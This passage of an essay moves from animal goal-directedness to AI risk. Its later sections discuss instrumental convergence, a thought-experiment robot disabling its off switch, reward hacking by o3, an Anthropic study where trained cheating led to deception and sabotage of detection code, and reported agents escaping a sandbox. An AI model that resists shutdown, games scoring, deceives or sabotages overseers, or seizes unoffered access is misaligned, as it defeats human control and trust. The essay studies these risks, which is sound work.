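Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what desires are in the actual world, much as chemistry identifies water as H₂O. Imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of something else doesn't refute the chemistry. Neander argued similarly that a cow produced by lightning would not really be a cow, since belonging to a species depends on ancestry. These replies show that an imaginary rat can't refute the theory by itself, but the comparison with water also reveals a weakness. The composition of water explains why it boils and dissolves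 salt. A rat's ancestry explains how it came to have its brain, but that brain would make it press the lever wherever it had come from. If we want goals to explain what an animal does next, it seems we shouldn't define them by its ancestry.

### Dretske on acting for a reason

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) centres on a related problem. Neurons respond to voltage and chemistry, so it is hard to see how what a brain state is about could make any difference to what an animal does. Similarly, a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would shatter even if the words she was singing meant nothing.

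Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The electrician's wiring of the thermostat is the *structuring cause*, which explains why that fall turns on the heating rather than opening the garage door. What a brain state is about can likewise be a structuring cause, because it can explain why the state now produces one movement rather than another.

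Suppose a light comes on whenever a rat can get sugar by pressing a lever. The light produces a state in the rat's brain that at first has no effect on pressing. After training, the state makes the rat press. Learning has connected the state to the movement because the state occurred when pressing would bring sugar. So what the state indicates helps explain why it makes the rat press, and for Dretske this is what it means to press for a reason.

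Some moths dive when they hear the ultrasound of a hunting bat. In their ancestors, an inner state indicated that a bat was near, and the moths in which it caused a dive survived. Dretske thought this explains only why there are so many moths wired this way. A moth alive today is wired this way because of its genes, and it would dive at the sound even if all the bats had disappeared before it hatched, so he concluded that it does not dive for a reason of its own.

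This is close to Sober's negative view that selection does not explain why an individual has its traits. Learning can explain this: if the lever had never brought sugar, this same rat, born to the same parents, would not be pressing it. Millikan and Neander both criticised Dretske for denying that selection can play this role too. As Helgeson notes, some defenders of teleosemantics rely on selection's being able to explain why individuals have their traits. If Sober is right, Dretske has the stronger position in that dispute.

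Dretske's account fits a habit more easily than a represented goal. The connection between light and pressing can't fully explain why rats stopped pressing a lever once sugar had made them ill. However, those rats had learned that the sugar was bad by eating it away from the lever, which still supports his broader claim that an animal's reasons come from its own experience.

### The agency perspective

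Some biologists and philosophers start from the organism instead. In *Bridging the explanatory gaps* (2022), Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh define biological agency as the capacity of living systems to take part in their own development, maintenance and function by adjusting to their conditions. They stress that this implies neither intention nor consciousness. In Sultan's experiments, genetically identical plants grew broader, thinner leaves in shade and put more of their growth into roots in poor soil.

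Walsh gave a fuller philosophical argument in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). Roughly, it is this:

1. We can observe that organisms pursue goals, by watching them change what they do as conditions change, without knowing anything about their ancestry.
2. A goal explains what an organism does, because the organism would have done something else if that had served the goal better.
3. Selection can act only among organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, and this is already goal-directed activity.
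4. So selection presupposes goal-directedness and does not explain it.

The first two premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, without knowing anything about evolution. His discovery did not explain how animals came to have hearts. Similarly, we can explain a rat's detour by its goal of reaching food and then ask why rats have that goal.

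The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weak. Selection also needs some way of copying genes before it can begin, yet the enzymes that now make copying accurate are products of selection. At most, the premise shows that some very simple form of self-maintenance existed before selection began. It doesn't follow that selection cannot explain how a rat regulates its temperature, and still less that it cannot explain why a rat works for sugar.

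Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. The biologist Michael Levin's laboratory briefly exposed fragments to a chemical that blocks the electrical connections between cells, and some of them grew a head at each end. When researchers cut these worms again weeks later, in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had altered their genes. Genes alone therefore don't determine the shape that a flatworm restores after injury.

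Levin, Josh Bongard and colleagues also made *xenobots*, clumps of frog embryo cells that can move around a dish. In 2021 they reported that swimming xenobots pushed loose frog cells into piles, and that some of the piles developed into new swimmers. The cycle usually stopped after a round or two. Xenobots had never existed before, so selection cannot have favoured frog cells for being good at making new ones this way.

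However, selection did produce the xenobots' parts. The xenobots swam with tiny hairs that frog embryos normally use to move fluid over their skin, and their cells stuck together as embryonic cells do. Piling up loose cells may be a by-product of swimming. Levin himself has said that evolution produces problem-solving machines rather than solutions to particular problems. This describes his flatworms well, and it resembles the argument that animals inherit an ability to learn rather than a list of responses. But it gives selection a large part in explaining why such problem-solvers exist.

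James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticised the whole approach in 2025, in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*. They divide goals into adaptations, which are the effects for which an organism's traits evolved, and mental representations of outcomes. Selection explains the first kind, and the second requires a kind of mind that we have no good reason to think bacteria and plants have. Neither kind fits the claim that all organisms share a goal-directedness that mechanisms and selection can't explain. DiFrisco and Gawne think that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved through natural selection, explain the examples better, and they see no evidence that talk of agency will lead to better experiments.

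Their division has no obvious place for system goals, which need be neither adaptations nor mental representations. For example, the two-headed flatworm returns to having two heads after an injury, but no ancestor benefited from a second head, and nobody has shown that the worm mentally represents one. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that the ability to restore a body plan is the adaptation, and that the chemical disrupted it, much as a giant dummy egg exploits an oystercatcher's preference for large eggs. This seems right, but then selection explains the ability, not the particular end the worm now reaches.

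The science writer Philip Ball defends the concept of agency in *How Life Works* (2023), treating it as a real feature of living things that biologists have been too reluctant to study. One way to defend such a view is to show that researchers can measure something close to agency. Ball has written about the work of Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who proposed in 2018 to measure how much a system's information about its surroundings matters to its survival. If a rat's knowledge of where food is were scrambled, with the rat and the food otherwise unchanged, its chance of staying alive might fall. The larger the fall, the more that knowledge matters. Researchers could use such a measure to compare a rat, a bacterium and a xenobot. But it doesn't show where the rat's abilities came from, so a high score would not be evidence against selection.

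Bourrat and Barron's 2026 relocation test also limits how widely we should attribute agency. A xenobot would probably fail the test because, although it can survive for a week or so on the food stored in its cells, it can make another xenobot only if someone supplies loose frog cells. Even if it passed, selection might still have contributed to its abilities.

Researchers could better test the strong version of the agency perspective by interfering with xenobots. They could scatter the piles, block the usual paths or change the shape of the dish. If xenobots changed their movements as needed to rebuild the piles, they would be pursuing an end for which selection had never prepared their cells. If they kept swimming as before, and whether piles formed depended on the dish, the by-product explanation would be enough.

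## Whether animal goals tell us about other intelligent systems

A xenobot's cells come from a frog, so natural selection shaped them even if it never shaped the xenobot as a whole. An AI system has no such ancestry, but people have still drawn conclusions about AI from the history of animals. The reassuring conclusion is that a machine built by people need not want to survive or dominate, since animals want these things because of natural selection. The alarming one is that training an AI system may produce goals that nobody intended, just as selection for fitness produced animals that pursue things other than fitness.

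### Intelligence without a survival instinct

The reassuring argument is roughly this:

1. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate others, because natural selection favoured those drives.
2. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
3. AI systems do not come from natural selection. People build them and decide what they are for.
4. So an AI system could be highly intelligent without wanting to survive or dominate.

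The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) starts from the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation that both brains and machines can do. In a passage reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He thinks people who expect robots to seize power are projecting alpha-male psychology onto intelligence in general. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his view that power-mad despots are a product of selection in one species of primate.

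Zador, who described the genomic bottleneck, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

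The elephants and Belyaev's foxes, which became far less aggressive within a few generations of breeding, are good evidence about dominance. They are weak evidence about the survival drive, because male elephants, female elephants and tame foxes all avoid danger. We have no example of an intelligent animal without a survival drive, since selection would have removed any such animal.

The argument also supports only the conclusion that an intelligent machine *need not* have these drives. Zador and LeCun go further and say that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. That follows only if the goals people give it provide no reason to seek power and it doesn't acquire the drives in some other way. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who feared death and wanted status. A model could learn to behave like them without undergoing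 any selection itself.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to calculate more digits of pi.

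Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis in 2013. If it were false, he argued, there would have to be some goal, such as making paperclips, that no highly intelligent system could have, even if its builders were determined to give it that goal. But suppose a system can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. Its builders could connect it to machinery that carries out those actions, and the combined system would act as a very capable paperclip maker. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why the system couldn't work out those actions, or why nobody could connect it to the machinery.

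Even if there are moral truths, an intelligent system could know them without caring about them, much as a person can know that smoking is harmful and keep smoking. This weakens the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is truly worth pursuing and then pursue it. The thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal needs a few exceptions, though. A simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system that wants above all to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

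The thesis implies, as Pinker argues, that the wish to dominate does not come with intelligence. By the same reasoning, kindness does not come with it either. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Some may arise far more often than others, as some RNA shapes do, so we can't tell from the possibility of a pi-obsessed genius how often a given kind of training would produce one.

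### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

The best-known reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun accepts that people can choose an AI system's goals. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that, unless designers take care to prevent it, AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Bostrom popularized the argument, which is usually called *instrumental convergence*. On this view, an AI system doesn't need a survival drive from natural selection to protect itself, because a system that can plan will predict that it can't finish its job if someone switches it off.

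The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in a public exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If the coffee is worth 1 and ε is the chance that the person switches the robot off before the coffee arrives, the robot's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan is to press the button, however small ε is, although nobody gave the robot a fear of death or a wish for power.

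LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out a safeguard. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot presses it only when ε, its chance of being switched off, is greater than c. If that chance is 1 per cent, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to stop the robot from pressing the button. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

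The safeguard works in this small example because the designer knows about the button. Zador's own suggestion shows how hard it is to think of everything. He doubted that killing people would be a robot's best strategy, and suggested that a very powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable barrier around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. A penalty for harming people would not rule out such a barrier. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is right for errands, but a robot whose job is to keep a household supplied never finishes its task.

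Russell also cited Facebook, which had once chosen content to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked there, had said the company stopped doing this several years earlier, and had used it as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took it as an example of capable people giving a powerful system the wrong objective. Both readings are fair, and the disagreement is about whether people will always notice a bad objective in time and still be able to change it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

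LeCun also argued that if the usefulness of power were a strong motive, orangutans would try to dominate one another more than they do. But a solitary orangutan may have little to gain from ruling others, and may not be able to foresee what it would gain. Humans are a better test, because they plan much further ahead. People who want to found a hospital, win an election or retire early all find money useful, and many pursue it for that reason. This fits instrumental convergence, but humans probably also inherit a desire for status, which could also explain why they pursue money.

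In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complained that both sides had missed the main question, which is how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek it. Suppose a system can either shut down now or stay on and later choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is better three times out of four. With 99 later outcomes, staying on is better 99 times out of 100. Turner and his colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. However, developers don't pick goals at random, and a trained system may not choose the best plan for its goals, so the results show why the danger is plausible but not how large it is.

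The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems have the kind of goals that instrumental convergence requires. He argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, from the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will sit there "until the end of time".

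This division leaves out many human goals. Someone saving for a pension has adopted a fairly narrow goal that she may later drop, but until then it gives her a reason to keep her job. To reason in this way, a system only needs to represent an outcome and plan towards it for long enough. The length of time matters because survival does little to help a model that answers one question and stops.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A commenter on Boudry's essay saw this as a form of self-preservation. OpenAI had set the agents a task, so the incident is consistent with Boudry's claim about idle models. We would also expect such behavior from instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access that nobody had offered them. But the incident does not show that they valued their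 own survival.

### Competition, breeding and going feral

Another reply to the reassuring argument is that AI systems are subject to natural selection. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they meet Lewontin's three conditions: there are many AI systems and they differ, some do better than others in the market, and developers copy features of the successful ones into the next generation. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. If he is right, AI systems could acquire selfish drives much as animals did.

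Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. We can therefore use Lewontin's conditions to tell that selection is happening, but not which traits it favours. Boudry and Friederich think it matters most who controls reproduction. They compare AI systems to domestic animals because people currently decide which systems to develop, release and copy.

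They add that competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. A bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, and the airline's security failures and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must favour selfish machines. But the example also shows that domestication depends on people noticing a fault and wanting it gone, as they do with plane crashes. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, competition will favour flattery, even if its developers never wanted it. Boudry and Friederich grant that a domesticated system can be dangerous, since an army might breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

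An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would deceive its breeders only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it should prove. But Russell's reasoning implies that a system that cares only about coffee also has a reason to hide anything that would lead people to replace it. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore holds only if the argument for instrumental convergence fails, and they set that argument aside as outside the scope of their paper.

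Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the test and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control (*Evolvable AI*, 2026). In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and rare failures are hard to find that way. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses. Testers who try it 10,000 times have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then each use it once a day, we should expect ten disasters a day.

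Boudry responds that people bred reliable dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They did, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, whereas a dog that bites is a single animal.

Both sides agree that AI systems could well become selfish and dangerous if they escaped human control and copied themselves with inherited variation. Boudry and Friederich call this *going feral*. Müller and colleagues think it is close, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws. Copying alone would not be enough for selection, which also needs variation. Boudry thinks going feral is much further off, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

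### From fitness and proxies to training

The alarming argument does not depend on AI systems competing or reproducing. It compares evolution with the training of a single system:

1. Natural selection kept organisms according to their fitness.
2. It nevertheless produced animals that pursue proxies for fitness, and the proxies lead them astray in new circumstances.
3. Training likewise keeps whatever improves a system's measured performance, without anyone designing what goes on inside.
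4. So training will probably produce AI systems that pursue proxies for what their developers intended.

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In *gradient descent*, the usual method, each small adjustment goes in the direction that improves the network's score on the training examples. After many adjustments, the network may perform very well, although nobody has written down how it does so.

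*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, set out the argument in detail. Training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The paper calls such a system a *mesa-optimizer*. Its goal can differ from the standard used to score it, and it can still score very well as long as the two call for the same behaviour during training.

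In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. It reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so training had not favoured the goal the researchers intended over the other.

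Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this kind of reasoning. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they explain that squirrels hoard nuts out of a simple urge, which mutation and selection could produce much more easily than a brain that stored food because it understood winter and wanted descendants. Squirrels' ancestors also had to survive winters long before any squirrel could think this way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to similarly strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the score.

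Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as their example from present-day AI. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but these ratings don't clearly distinguish a chatbot that does what is good for the user from one that does whatever earns a good rating. The same ambiguity arises for the rat whose ancestors' sweet food was always rich in energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which becomes dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality.

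They conclude that a far more intelligent system would probably pursue strange goals with no place for people, and that human extinction would be a side effect. This goes well beyond the comparison with evolution. Even if training always produced proxies, some might be harmless or close to what the developers wanted. The conclusion also depends on instrumental convergence, or something like it, to explain why a strange goal would lead a machine to act against people.

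### Whether training resembles evolution

Human goals may not count as a failure if Sotala is right that evolution never aimed at fitness, or if Cannell is right that humans have been very successful by that measure. The more serious objections are to the comparison between evolution and training.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that evolution works on two levels. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with a reward system, and the brain then learns during the animal's life. Most of what it learns is lost when the animal dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, assuming two per second, while selection alters the genes only once in that time. So selection could influence what people want only indirectly, while gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly.

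Pope adds that modern people are not an example of a system that learned in one environment and then misbehaved in another. Someone who eats too much ice cream today inherited much the same reward system as her ancestors on the savannah, but she learned her tastes in a world with ice cream. In AI terms, she and her ancestors are separate training runs. Langosco's program, by contrast, was a single trained network that played both versions of the game.

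This objection works against a careless version of the comparison, but it doesn't apply to every animal case. Mayflies inherit the response that makes them lay eggs on dry roads, which is much closer to what happened in the video game. But mayflies are much less like AI systems than humans are, so the animal cases that fit the argument best are not the most worrying ones.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2021 that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution. He compares evolution to the programmers, who write the learning method and decide what it rewards, and a child's learning to training. Pope agrees that human learning is more informative than evolution, but he considers that a very low standard.

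The change of comparison makes the outlook less bleak, because what people find rewarding as they grow up is a fair guide to what they later value, but it does not make unintended goals unlikely. The gosling that imprinted on Lorenz's boots and the rams that preferred goats acquired their goals by learning. Parents who punish lying may raise an honest child or one who takes care not to get caught, and for a while they may not be able to tell which. Byrnes doesn't think his comparison shows that AI is safe.

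Many animals besides humans pursue proxies, including oystercatchers, jewel beetles and mayflies, so the evidence is broader than critics suggest when they object that human evolution happened only once. But all these animals are products of natural selection, and many share old reward mechanisms. Even if a thousand species showed that selection usually produces proxies, we would learn little from them about whether a different process would.

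Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the details of biology are not essential, because any way of growing a mind without designing it is likely to run into complications. They may be right, but in that case the argument rests on how training works, and evolution is an illustration rather than the main evidence.

It is more useful to check whether the causes that kept animals from aiming at fitness are also present in training. One cause was that no ancestor could represent fitness. Hubinger and colleagues noticed this difference between evolution and training, since early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard. A language model has read a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before developers start to reward it for either, so training could build the model's goals directly from those ideas.

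Late feedback is a problem in training AI systems too. Developers usually score an answer long before anyone knows whether the advice in it worked, so they may reward advice that merely sounds good.

Animals and trained programs both often pursue proxies that were simple and good enough, but developers can add training examples in which pursuing the proxy does not achieve the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a different place in a small share of the training levels, the program went for the coin much more reliably. Birds became better at rejecting cuckoo eggs for a similar reason, but only after they had lost many broods to cuckoos.

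Finally, an animal's circumstances can change faster than selection can respond. Developers can retrain a model in weeks, so this should matter less for AI, provided that they notice the problem and the model has not already done serious harm. The animal cases give good reason to expect models to learn proxies wherever training fails to separate them from the intended goal, but much less reason to think that developers can't find and correct them.

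### Evidence from trained models

Since 2025, researchers have had more direct evidence about AI systems than any comparison with animals can provide. In June of that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had tried to cheat on programming and research tasks that a computer scored automatically. In one group of tasks, the model could see exactly how the scoring worked, and it exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent. In another group, where it generally could not see this, it exploited the scoring in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or less than 1 per cent. In one case, the model was asked to make a program run faster, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. METR also asked the model ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

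This result bears on the claim that training produces systems that pursue a proxy for the intended goal. A high score usually goes along with good work, but when o3 could get a high score without doing good work, it often did. Its answers suggest that it did not simply misunderstand what people wanted. But METR did not control how OpenAI had trained the model, so the result can't show which rewards produced the cheating. It also doesn't show whether o3 represents a high score as worth having or has merely learned a habit of exploiting scorers. Devaluation experiments test for the same distinction in rats.

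In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment in which they did control the training. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick ended the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about deceiving them. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

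In this experiment, rewarding one kind of behaviour produced wider aims that the trainers did not choose. The researchers had made it easy for the model to discover how to cheat, so the figures don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, and the new instructions broke that association.

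Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly note that the sabotage was unexpected, while Pope could point out that a sentence or two in the instructions removed most of the problem. He could add that natural selection provides no similar way to inform a squirrel of the purpose of its nuts.
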